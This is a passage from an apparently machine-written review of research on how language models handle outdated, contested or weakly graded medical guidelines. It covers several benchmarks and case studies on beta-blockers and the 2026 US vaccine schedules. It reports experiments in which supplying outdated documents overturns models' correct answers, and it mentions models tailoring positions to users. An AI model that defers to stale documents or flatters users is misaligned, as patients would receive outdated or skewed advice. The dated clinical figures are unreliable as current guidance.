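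Without search, an average of 70.9% of the plans followed the updated guidance, and the rest often followed the superseded advice. Newer and larger models did better. On a general set of 3,200 cases from the same reference, the seven models averaged 77.4%, ranging from 71.6% to 83.1%.

The 6.5-point gap does not cleanly measure the effect of recent changes, because the cases differ and, for the updated guidance, the grader also had a checklist of what had changed. A comparison on the same cases is more informative. When the team supplied the revised page, the average rose by 15 points, so about half of the 29-point shortfall was due to missing or outdated knowledge that the page could correct. The other half remained even when the model was given the answer, which suggests that some of what looks like outdated knowledge in a closed-book test is ordinary difficulty.

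The grader, itself a Gemini model, gave the same rating as physicians on 89% of 200 plans. These were general cases, however, and Bergamaschi and colleagues say the grading of updated guidance still needs independent validation.

### How models follow guidelines they have not seen

Models can follow a recommendation they have never seen if an earlier paper gave similar advice, as with advice on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* also gives other reasons. Its benchmark, CPGBench, contains 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025. The researchers manually examined 20 GPT-4o responses on guidelines published after the model's release in May 2024.

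Some of the new guidelines repeated old advice. The US recommendation that everyone aged six months or older get a yearly flu vaccine, for example, appears in both the 2022–23 and 2024–25 guidelines. Other advice required only tact to follow, such as encouraging a reluctant person with a gambling problem to seek help. The grader was also sometimes too generous. When a guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp for an eye cancer, GPT-4o received credit for mentioning "newer therapies, like immunotherapy".

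A test that uses whole guidelines published after a model's cutoff will therefore underestimate how much of the model's knowledge is outdated, because much of the guidelines' content predates the cutoff. TempoMed-Bench and the BMJ test mostly avoid this problem because their questions cover only what changed.

CPGBench shows how much of a model's failure to give guideline advice is unrelated to the guideline's age. For each recommendation, the researchers generated a patient-clinician conversation and cut it off just before the clinician gave the advice. The model under test then wrote the next reply. GPT-5 included the recommendation in 63% of its replies, and the other seven models in 22% to 50%. The benchmark reports results by region and specialty rather than by year, so it can't show whether accuracy declines as guidelines age.

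When the models read the complete conversation, they picked out the recommendation 71% to 90% of the time. The researchers describe the difference as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. However, a model can find a recommendation in a text without having learned it beforehand. Naming the guideline it came from is a better test of memory, and the models did this only 4% to 30% of the time. A reply can also be sound medical advice but omit the one recommendation the grader was looking for.

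In every model, the share of replies with the right advice differed between specialties by far more than chance would explain. It was highest on average in preventive medicine, while no model reached 55% in radiology or thoracic surgery. Advice on prevention is often general and easy to include in a reply, so the difference may have nothing to do with how often the guidance changes. An error map based on these figures alone would still mark surgery as riskier than prevention.

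### New cases and old answer keys

Several benchmarks compare a model's performance on patient cases published before and after its training cutoff. These benchmarks don't measure the effect of changed guidance, because a case published last month can have a diagnosis that doctors have known for a century. A model may do worse on the later cases only because it read the earlier ones, with their answers, during training.

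Models score lower on cases from after their cutoffs in some studies but not in others. In *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly 10 points less on later ones. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set, but the largest drop was 3.99%. The benchmark's developers attribute the drops to both leaked answers and outdated knowledge, and their comparison can't separate the two. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found almost no difference for GPT-5 working alone on 61 cases, with 75.6% correct before the cutoff and 75.5% after. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better on the later cases. With so few cases, the study could have missed a moderate drop, but it found no sign that diagnosis gets worse at the cutoff, as knowledge of changed treatments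 might.

Answer keys also go out of date. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* shows this with MedGUIDE, a set of questions based on US cancer guidelines. The liver cancer guideline has not changed since MedGUIDE's developers wrote the questions, but the lung cancer guideline has changed so much that most of the answer key for the lung questions is wrong. After the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current guidelines, its score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on the liver questions but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the lung questions. On lung cancer cases with a current key, its score rose from 44.8% to 58.4%, so its score on the old lung questions fell because it had learned the new guidance.

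High scores against that key are therefore ambiguous. GPT-5.4 matched it on 82.1% of the lung questions and Claude Opus 4.6 on 50.6%, a 31.5-point lead for GPT-5.4. On the unchanged liver questions, its lead was only 15.5 points. The extra 16 points could mean that GPT-5.4 follows older lung cancer guidance more often, but two sets of questions on different cancers are weak evidence for that.

TempoMed-Bench may have the same problem on a smaller scale. Guan and colleagues could compare only guidelines whose full text is in PubMed Central, so a recommendation listed as current in their answer key may already have been replaced by one published elsewhere. A model that gives the newer recommendation would then lose a point for a correct answer.

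## Tests on contested evidence and weak recommendations

Researchers can fix an outdated answer key by replacing the old recommendation with the new one, but only if experts agree on the new one. On a contested question, a model can err by presenting one side as settled, as ChatGPT did on breast cancer screening, or by hedging so heavily that the reader learns nothing. A later training cutoff doesn't prevent either error.

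Contested advice and outdated advice still overlap, because when evidence is weak, experts can disagree and the next trial can change the advice. In US cardiology, for example, recommendations based on opinion were less likely to last than those supported by several trials. Experts can agree on an answer, dispute it for some years and then agree on a different one. Researchers who write a test during the dispute may mark an answer as outdated while competent experts still defend it.

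### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Cardiologists agree that patients with an ejection fraction below 40% after a heart attack should take beta-blockers. They disagree mainly about patients with a preserved ejection fraction (50% or more).

The original advice covered nearly everyone. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore et al., 2026) describes an early trial in which 7.2% of patients on the beta-blocker propranolol died, compared with 9.8% of those on a placebo. A meta-analysis in the late 1990s found 23% fewer deaths with long-term use, and guidelines recommended lifelong treatment. But most of these trials took place before doctors routinely reopened the blocked artery within hours and prescribed statins. Those treatments leave less damage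 for a beta-blocker to offset.

Results from new trials began to appear in 2024. Each hazard ratio in the table is the rate of events in the group that started or stopped the drug, divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio below 1 therefore favors starting the drug in some rows and stopping it in others.

| Study | Ejection fraction | Change tested | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
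|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI, 2024 | 50% or more | Starting | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| ABYSS, 2024 | 40% or more | Stopping | 1.16 (1.01–1.33) |
| REBOOT, 2025 | Above 40% | Starting | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK, 2025 | 40% or more | Starting | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |
| Pooled trials, 17,801 patients, 2025 | 50% or more | Starting | 0.97 (0.87–1.07) |
| Pooled trials, 1,885 patients, 2025 | 40–49% | Starting | 0.75 (0.58–0.97) |
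| SMART-DECISION, 2026 | Above 40% | Stopping | 0.80 (0.57–1.13) |

REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK reported different results in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and they also counted different events. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* reports that REBOOT counted deaths, new heart attacks and hospital stays for heart failure, while BETAMI-DANBLOCK added strokes, dangerous heart rhythms and unplanned procedures to reopen arteries. The benefit in BETAMI-DANBLOCK came largely from heart attacks, which affected 5.0% of patients on the drug and 6.7% of those not on it. Deaths barely differed, at 4.2% and 4.4%, according to Roten, Mounsey and Paulus.

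*Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* suggests two more reasons. BETAMI-DANBLOCK had a larger share of patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction (40–49%), and fewer of its patients took other protective drugs. The pooled results support the first reason, since the benefit appears only in the 40–49% group, although that group is small.

Trials of stopping the drug also seemed to conflict. SMART-DECISION ruled out that stopping was worse by more than an agreed margin, but ABYSS did not. ABYSS counted all hospital stays for cardiovascular reasons, and doctors may admit a patient more readily when they know the patient has stopped a drug. When researchers pooled the two trials, stopping narrowly passed the test, with an upper confidence limit of 1.24 for the hazard ratio and a margin of 1.25.

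Experts draw different conclusions from these results. Jernberg (2026), a REDUCE-AMI investigator, argues in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* that guidelines should drop routine long-term use for patients with a preserved ejection fraction and no other reason to take the drug, such as angina. Cleland (2026) urges caution in *Withholding beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*. EBSCO, which publishes summaries of evidence for doctors, concludes that long-term use slightly reduces heart attacks but not deaths when the ejection fraction is at least 40%.

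Guidelines differ too. The 2025 US guideline took REDUCE-AMI into account but kept its strongest recommendation for starting beta blockers within 24 hours in all patients who can take them. Separate US advice is for doctors to reconsider the drugs after a year in stable patients with a preserved ejection fraction. The 2023 European guideline gives a weaker recommendation for patients with an ejection fraction above 40%. According to GPnotebook's *NICE guidance*, NICE tells doctors to offer beta blockers, consider continuing them for 12 months if the ejection fraction is not reduced, and then discuss whether to stop. None of this advice reflects the 2025 trials.

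A good answer for a patient with a preserved ejection fraction would therefore have changed several times in under three years.

| Date of the question | What a good answer would contain |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | US guidelines recommend the drug more firmly than European ones. The supporting trials are decades old, and new ones are under way. |
| Late 2024 | The guidelines stand, but REDUCE-AMI found no benefit from starting. ABYSS could not show that stopping later is safe. |
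| September 2025 | The new US guideline still recommends starting. Two large trials disagree, and the reason is unclear. |
| December 2025 | Pooled data show no benefit at 50% or more and a probable benefit at 40–49%. Guidelines have not caught up. |
| Late 2026 | The same, plus growing evidence that stable patients can stop after a year. Nobody should stop without asking their doctor. |

Lifelong beta-blocker treatment was standard advice in the 1990s, disputed by 2024, and probably outdated for these patients by the end of 2025. Ahmed and colleagues list this change as a recent reversal. The word "reversal" fits lifelong treatment much better than it fits starting the drug, which the US guideline still recommends.

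### Weak recommendations in firm language

A model can overstate how sure a guideline's writers were, even when everyone accepts the guideline. Many guideline panels use GRADE, a system that rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence. A weak recommendation means the right choice may depend on the patient, so panels word it cautiously on purpose.

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested whether GPT-5 keeps that caution. They took all 59 statements from four European guidelines on colonoscopy and bowel polyps, wrote a short patient case for each, and asked the model for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three specialists judged whether each response matched the guideline's content and whether its wording fitted the strength of the recommendation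 and the evidence behind it. Using "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation counted as a failure.

The content matched in 54 of 59 cases (92%), but the wording was suitable in only 44 (75%). It was suitable for 38 of 44 strong recommendations and only 5 of 15 weak ones. (These subgroup counts add up to 43, not 44, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.) An ordinary accuracy test would have recorded the 92% and missed the unsuitable wording.

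The team then asked the same questions with an instruction to consider the strength of the recommendation and its evidence, and to word the answer accordingly. The number of suitably worded responses rose to 56 of 59. GPT-5 can't have achieved this by hedging everything, because that would have failed on the strong recommendations. It seems able to recall or infer how firm a recommendation is, but often leaves this out unless asked.

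The test has limits. The specialists knew the official ratings when they judged the wording, and one of them had helped write the cases. The team tested only one model, once per question. The second prompt told the model exactly what the specialists would score, so the result shows what the model can do rather than what ordinary users will get.

### Vague answers about preventive care

Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, found the opposite tendency. They turned all 142 recommendations that the USPSTF had published by May 2025 into questions from simulated patients, such as a 70-year-old former smoker asking about screening for a swollen aorta. They tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, with three models in both rounds. They used GPT-4.1 mini to judge twice whether each response agreed with the USPSTF,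 and kept only the cases where the two judgments matched.

Average agreement rose from 55% in 2025 to 68% in 2026. The best model in 2025, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 67%, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 88% in 2026. The three models tested in both rounds scored almost the same each time, so the improvement came from newer models, not from a change in the test.

| USPSTF grade | Recommendations | Agreement in 2025 | Agreement in 2026 |
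|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended, substantial benefit | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| B: recommended, at least moderate benefit | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| C: for selected patients, small benefit | 8 | 92% | 95% |
| D: recommended against | 22 | 62% | 83% |
| I: insufficient evidence | 58 | 28% | 41% |

Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute the mismatches mainly to models avoiding definite statements. Their raters found hedging, or advice to seek more information, in 98% of responses in 2025 and 85% in 2026. Such hedging would explain the high score for grade C, where the official advice leaves the decision to doctor and patient. The prompt may have encouraged hedging, because the simulated patients said twice that they wanted only hypothetical, non-binding advice.

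Other results from the same study suggest that hedging is only part of the explanation. Without the disclaimer, the share of hedged responses fell from 85% to 51%, but average agreement rose only from 68% to 70%. Grade I also accounts for about three-quarters of all mismatches in 2026. On those questions, the USPSTF clearly states that research has not shown whether the service does more good than harm. "Talk to your doctor about the benefits" is just as cautious but omits that the benefits are unknown.

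Models did better when the researchers asked for a letter grade. GPT-5.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash each matched the official grade 94% of the time, although grade I was still the hardest for models overall. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helped, and GPT-5.5 then reached 96% agreement in its written advice.

Agreement was lowest for children, at 36% in 2026, but this may be because grade I is common there, not because the advice changes quickly. The scores also depend on the judgment of one model, GPT-4.1 mini. Two of its runs can agree and both be wrong, and no human checked them. The second round also used the 2025 recommendations, so a model could have lost a point for giving advice from a later update.

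### Weighing studies that conflict

A model may fail to say that evidence is uncertain because it never learned the evidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models the studies to read. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and the model can also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

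The best of the 25 models, DeepSeek V3, gave the reviewers' answer 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 60%. The best human expert, working under time pressure, scored higher but below 75%. Since the models were given the studies, old training data can't be the main cause of these errors. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". In one example, two studies compared early and delayed HIV treatment in people who also had a fungal infection. One found that early treatment raised the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction, and the model answered "higher". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases and the people diagnosing the reaction knew which treatment each patient had received.

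A model can also be too cautious. Three trials compared bystander CPR using only chest compressions with CPR that included rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, and the model answered "no difference". But when the reviewers pooled the trials, survival was 21% higher with compressions alone. The model had apparently tallied the trials' individual results instead of combining their data.

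Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence and with agreement among the studies. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when every study supported the review's conclusion and 41% when none did. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers measured agreement by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer from each study alone, so questions that were hard for the model would tend to count as ones where the studies disagreed.

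Polzak and colleagues also told models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence, but the pattern remained. A similar instruction worked well in the endoscopy study. A likely reason is that GPT-5 could draw on ratings that an expert panel had published, whereas the models in MedEvidence had to judge the studies themselves. Prompting may therefore help less with a dispute that no panel has yet assessed.

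### Outdated advice that nobody gave

*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* introduces ConflictMedQA, also called DriftMedQA, which tests whether a model accepts two contradictory recommendations. Its developers took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. They placed both versions in 11 kinds of patient story, some of which included a bias such as self-diagnosis, to make 4,290 scenarios. A model had to endorse or reject the advice in each one.

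GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 40% of the altered advice. Its average of 65% was the best of the seven models. A model that endorsed everything would score 50%. Even the most consistent model, the small Ministral 8B, endorsed both versions in 34% of the scenario pairs where it had endorsed at least one.

The team tried two remedies. The first, retrieval, added the two most relevant of the 195 current recommendations. The second, preference tuning, trained three smaller models on pairs of better and worse responses to favor the current versions.

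| Share of pairs with both versions endorsed | Neither remedy | Retrieval | Retrieval and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 70% | 26% |

Retrieval alone made these two models less consistent, perhaps because a document on the same subject made them more likely to agree with any proposal in the scenario. Combining retrieval with tuning worked best for every model given both. But the document collection and the tuning data contained the recommendations used in the test, so the result doesn't show that either remedy would help with advice the developers had not anticipated.

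Guan and colleagues' objection that the researchers made up the "outdated" versions applies to all these results. In 53 of the 195 pairs, the main change was the strength of the wording, for example from "may consider" to "should recommend". A sensible reader could accept both wordings for the right patient. ConflictMedQA therefore can't show whether models give more outdated answers when guidelines change often.

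### When official bodies disagree

A real change to US childhood vaccine recommendations left two official schedules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics had published a single schedule since 1995, according to Briefly's *Pediatricians urge Americans to stick with previous vaccine schedule*. In January 2026, the federal government reduced its routine vaccine recommendations for all children from 17 diseases to 11. The academy then issued its own schedule, which covers 18 diseases.

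Under the federal schedule, parents of children who are not at high risk should decide with a doctor whether to vaccinate them against COVID-19, influenza, meningococcal disease, and hepatitis A and B, CBS News reports. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the change followed "an exhaustive review of the evidence", aligned the US with international consensus, and strengthened informed consent, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). The academy called the change "dangerous and unnecessary", said it departed from longstanding medical evidence, and challenged it in court.

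The academy's schedule keeps the CDC's earlier routine recommendations, and the American Medical Association supports it, according to the association's *Pediatric vaccines*. Axios' *Trump's vaccine changes pit doctors against the government* (2026) reports that some organizations representing smaller groups of health professionals support the federal change, including the Independent Medical Alliance, which called it a "long-overdue recalibration".

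A model trained before January 2026 would most likely give the old joint schedule. Its answer would be outdated by the CDC's standard but close to the academy's current advice. A good answer would include both schedules with their dates, who supports each and why, and the fact that the federal change lacks broad support among medical societies.

The schedule's history would have given little warning of the split. President Trump had ordered a reassessment in December 2025, and a Las Vegas pediatrician told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the vaccine data had not changed. A hazard rate based on how often new trials overturn old advice doesn't account for political decisions.

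No published test seems to have asked models about the two schedules. The closest is *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which uses scripted conversations about vaccines with simulated users who hold different views. One user is undecided and mentions one friend who follows the full schedule and another who delays every vaccine. Such scripts can show whether a model changes its position to suit the user, which would be another way of taking a side without saying so.

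### Choosing the correct answer

Someone has to decide what counts as correct in all of these tests. Johnson and Gaissmaier leave open whether the standard should be the USPSTF, another authority or practicing clinicians, and they cite research showing that preventive advice often differs between countries. For example, if the USPSTF gives a service a grade I but a medical society recommends it, a model that follows the society loses a point even though its answer has official support.

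Clinicians still disagree when asked directly. The emergency physician John Lee, writing as hitdoc in *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth*, discusses a June 2026 comparison of AI systems in *Nature Medicine*. Twelve clinicians rated answers to 100 real medical questions, with three rating each answer. Their agreement on a four-point scale was only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.10 to 0.20. They agreed much more on whether an answer was acceptable at all.

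Lee argues that an answer key only records the latest consensus, which may be wrong. One of his examples is hormone therapy for menopause. After a large trial reported harm in 2002, many women went without an effective treatment. Lee says the alarm went too far because the trial had combined women near menopause with women well past it. His argument is a good reason to date every answer key, but it doesn't make all answers equally defensible. Seven trials and pooled analyses, for example, have greatly narrowed the beta-blocker dispute without ending it.

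Researchers could record more than one correct answer to each question. The answer key would list which bodies have taken a position, when, how strongly, and on what evidence. A grader could then score separately whether the model reported a position accurately, conveyed its strength, and mentioned any serious disagreement. In late 2026, for example, "start a beta-blocker" for a patient with a preserved ejection fraction agrees with the US guideline but conflicts with the pooled trials. A forecast of outdated answers should count such questions separately, or its apparent success may depend on which authority the researchers chose.

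## Experiments that give models the current or the outdated document

If a model makes an error because its training text is old, giving it the current guideline should correct the error. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested this in April 2024, days after the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B. GPT-4's training had ended before the new version appeared. The team wrote five patient cases for which the two versions give different advice. One patient was a 36-year-old man with a raised liver enzyme and 3,000 units of viral DNA per milliliter of blood. The threshold for treating such a patient fell from 20,000 units in the 2015 guideline to 2,000 in the 2024 version, so he now qualifies.

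GPT-4 answered each question from memory and then again with the whole 2024 guideline attached. On average, seven physicians found that 51% of the answers from memory agreed with the guideline, compared with 91% of those written with the document. Without it, GPT-4 mostly gave the 2015 advice.

With five cases and seven raters, each percentage comes from only 35 ratings. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the 51% is weak evidence about current models. The study is more useful as a record of the best case, in which the question names the guideline and someone has already chosen the right document.

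A larger test in neurology had a similar result. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, wrote 130 questions on 13 guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology and asked each one four times. GPT-4o answered 60% correctly without retrieval and 87% when software retrieved passages from those guidelines. With retrieval, it did better on direct questions (92%) than on patient cases (82%). Patient cases share fewer words with the guidelines, which probably made the right passages harder to find.

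### Models that search for themselves

Outside such tests, a search tool has to find the guideline among many other documents. Masanneck and colleagues also tried a version of Llama 3.1 that searches the web. It answered 67% of the questions correctly, not significantly more than GPT-4o did from memory. Because the two systems use different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

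Some of the errors came from the retrieved documents. One answer merged contradictory guidelines on a heart defect, and another repeated an outdated dosage threshold. Models also made such errors from memory, for example by relying on a 2010 protocol for diagnosing brain death. The study does not report how common each type of error was.

Guan and colleagues reran the TempoMed-Bench questions with two search systems, ToolUniverse (a collection of biomedical tools that includes literature search) and Biomni (an AI agent for biomedical research). The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the current guideline and about the older version it replaced.

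| Model and search system | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The team reports that search changed results by −3.15 to +14.14 points, but the two extremes come from different tasks. The 14-point gain was on older guidelines, where the models had far more room to improve. On current guidelines, the largest gain was 5.6 points, and the other three changes were small enough to be due to chance.

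In one case, GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 found the right Spanish guideline on a rare digestive tumor but still answered incorrectly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicting documents that a web search had added. Another possible cause is that the model never received the guideline's recommendation. In the search log, the step that fetched the guideline returned its abstract, which gives no advice on the question.

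Retrieval can also help one model and harm another. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with breast and prostate cancer guidelines from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, many of which exist in several versions. Some of the questions mention an outdated standard alongside the current one. The study compared the models' answers from memory with their answers using three common retrieval methods, all of which split guidelines into passages of fixed length.

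| Model | Fully correct from memory | Fully correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2% | 30.6–42.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.3% | 51.9–62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5% | 43.5–50.9% |

A likely explanation is that Llama and DeepSeek could answer few questions about these guidelines on their own, so almost any relevant passage helped, whereas Gemini could already answer many, so passages had more correct answers to turn wrong. But outdated passages may not be the main reason for Gemini's drop. Its score fell even further on questions written for patients, from 43.1% to between 9.7% and 30.6%, and Kumar and colleagues attribute these low scores to overly clinical language.

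The team's own system, SentryLine, follows each guideline's structure and checks whether the answer uses the newest version. With Gemini, it got 59.3% of the questions with an outdated standard fully correct. The version check doesn't seem to explain this result, because the other two models did slightly better on those questions without the check.

### Parts of a revision that models miss

A model with search may give a wrong answer because the search failed or because the model misused what it found. Zeng and colleagues tested the second problem separately in ChronoEvo, a benchmark from October 2026. They gave each model an old recommendation and a passage from the updated guideline, and asked it to write the new recommendation.

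They started from the guideline sequences behind TempoMed-Bench and kept pairs in which the later document clearly revised the earlier one. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 candidate changes. A second check, also by GPT-5, left 1,709 changes from 308 pairs of guideline versions. The 12 categories are:

- additions (541), removals (75) and replacements (73)
- changes to diagnosis (177), procedures (164) and monitoring (76)
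- changes to dose or schedule (152), to strength or certainty (149) and to thresholds (116)
- wider (104) and narrower (65) eligible populations
- other changes (17)

GPT-5 then graded each response on three measures:

- Recognition: the response reflects the direction or meaning of the change.
- Clinical correctness: the response is consistent with the current recommendation.
- Full incorporation: the response includes every clinically important part of the change, such as who is eligible, the threshold, the dose and the strength of the advice.

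An answer can reflect a change in medical advice and still be incomplete or wrong. The new hepatitis B advice is to treat people aged 12 or older who have more than 2,000 units of viral DNA and a raised liver enzyme. The answer "Start treatment at lower virus levels than before" reflects the change but leaves out most of the details. "Treat everyone with more than 2,000 units" also reflects it, but is clinically wrong because it omits the enzyme condition.

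| Model | Recognition | Clinical correctness | Full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 91.3% | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 78.0% | 58.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 91.9% | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 53.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
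| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, fully incorporated only 77.9% of the changes. Zeng and colleagues emphasize the gap between recognizing a change and fully incorporating it, which was 20 percentage points for Sol and up to 37 for the others. Clinical correctness is more relevant for predicting wrong answers, because an incomplete answer can still be safe. By that measure, Sol was wrong 8.4% of the time with the right passage in its input.

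Two surgeons reviewed 300 responses and judged that 144 did not fully incorporate the change. Of these, 61 (42%) were also clinically incorrect. The prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which may explain some of the missing detail.

### Revisions that leave old advice behind

Zeng and colleagues also counted how often responses kept outdated advice, but they analysed this in detail only for Qwen3 4B, one of the smallest models. It kept outdated advice in 5.9% of its responses, with rates of 3.0% for additions and 10.7% for changes in strength or certainty.

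The next table compares four types of change with additions. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of keeping outdated content were twice as high as for an addition. The ratios are adjusted for text length, the similarity of the old and new wording, and the number of years between versions.

| Type of change | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Strength or certainty | 4.40 (1.84–10.54) |
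| Wider population | 3.61 (1.33–9.80) |
| Narrower population | 3.50 (1.34–9.14) |
| Procedure | 2.60 (1.22–5.55) |

Additions are an easy comparison because there is little old advice for a model to keep. The intervals are also wide, since 10.7% of the 149 changes in strength is only about 16 responses. The pattern still makes sense, because a change from "should" to "may", or from adults to adults and adolescents, leaves most of the old sentence intact, and a model can easily copy too much of it. GPT-5 had a related weakness in the colonoscopy test, where it often worded weak recommendations too firmly.

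The number of years between versions was not significantly associated with whether models kept outdated content. A forecast based on how often a guideline changes would therefore fail to predict these errors, unless the guideline's history also shows which types of change are common.

The team then told Qwen3 4B to give the updated evidence priority over the old recommendation. The share of responses with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation, which requires a response to include every part of the new advice, rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

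### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

In the ChronoEvo tests described above, every model received the updated evidence. Ahmed and colleagues studied what happens when a model receives only the old advice. Their benchmark has 317 reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One of the legal reversals is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision that courts no longer have to defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws.

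For each reversal, the team took the old and new recommendations from official sources and put each into a one-line document with its year. They first asked the model the question without a document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with the old document, and counted the answer as overturned if it was no longer clearly correct.

The most realistic version introduced the old advice neutrally, as documentation retrieved from a given year. In medicine, this overturned 37% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 30% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Adding an instruction to follow the document "if it conflicts with prior knowledge" raised the rates to 75% for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Calling the document "most current", without that instruction, raised Qwen's rate to 61% but Llama's only to 34%.

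Outside medicine, the neutral wording overturned 29% to 44% of Qwen's correct answers and 15% to 17% of Llama's, depending on the field. The table gives the results when the document was labelled "most current" and the model was told to follow it. The wording used for GPT-5.5 is less certain.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
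| Qwen2.5 72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 (89%) | 12 of 46 (26%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

GPT-5.5's 74 overturned medical answers, a rate of 89%, most likely come from a prompt that told the model to trust the document over its own knowledge, which covered almost all of the current advice. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which wording they used for GPT-5.5, but their appendix describes the instruction to follow the document as the standard wording in their behavioral tests, and the rate is close to those for the large open models under that instruction. If GPT-5.5 did receive it, the result mainly shows that the model follows such an instruction, and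 a developer who writes one for a search product takes a real risk. It doesn't show that an old page in ordinary search results would overturn nine answers in ten. The team reports no result for a current frontier model with a prompt that was clearly neutral.

When six open models received the current medical document instead, each gave the current answer on at least 86 of the 87 questions, so the models did not ignore documents in general.

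A model that recognized a document as outdated could still be misled by it. In a separate prompt, the team asked the two small models whether each medical document was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen labelled 76 of the outdated documents as uncertain. When the team then told the models to follow the documents, Llama failed on 35 of 53 questions where it had labelled the document superseded, and Qwen failed on 36 of 49 where it had labelled the document uncertain.

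GPT-4o graded the answers in these experiments, and it can be an unreliable judge of changed facts. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had models grade with an answer key that contradicted what they had learned. GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by 8 to 49 points, because it often marked answers by its own knowledge instead of the key. GPT-5, which graded ChronoEvo, lost at most 2.8 points. But the problem seems small in the outdated-document experiments, where GPT-4o confused a current answer with an outdated one only twice in the 200 answers that people also labelled.

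### Dates and expiry notices

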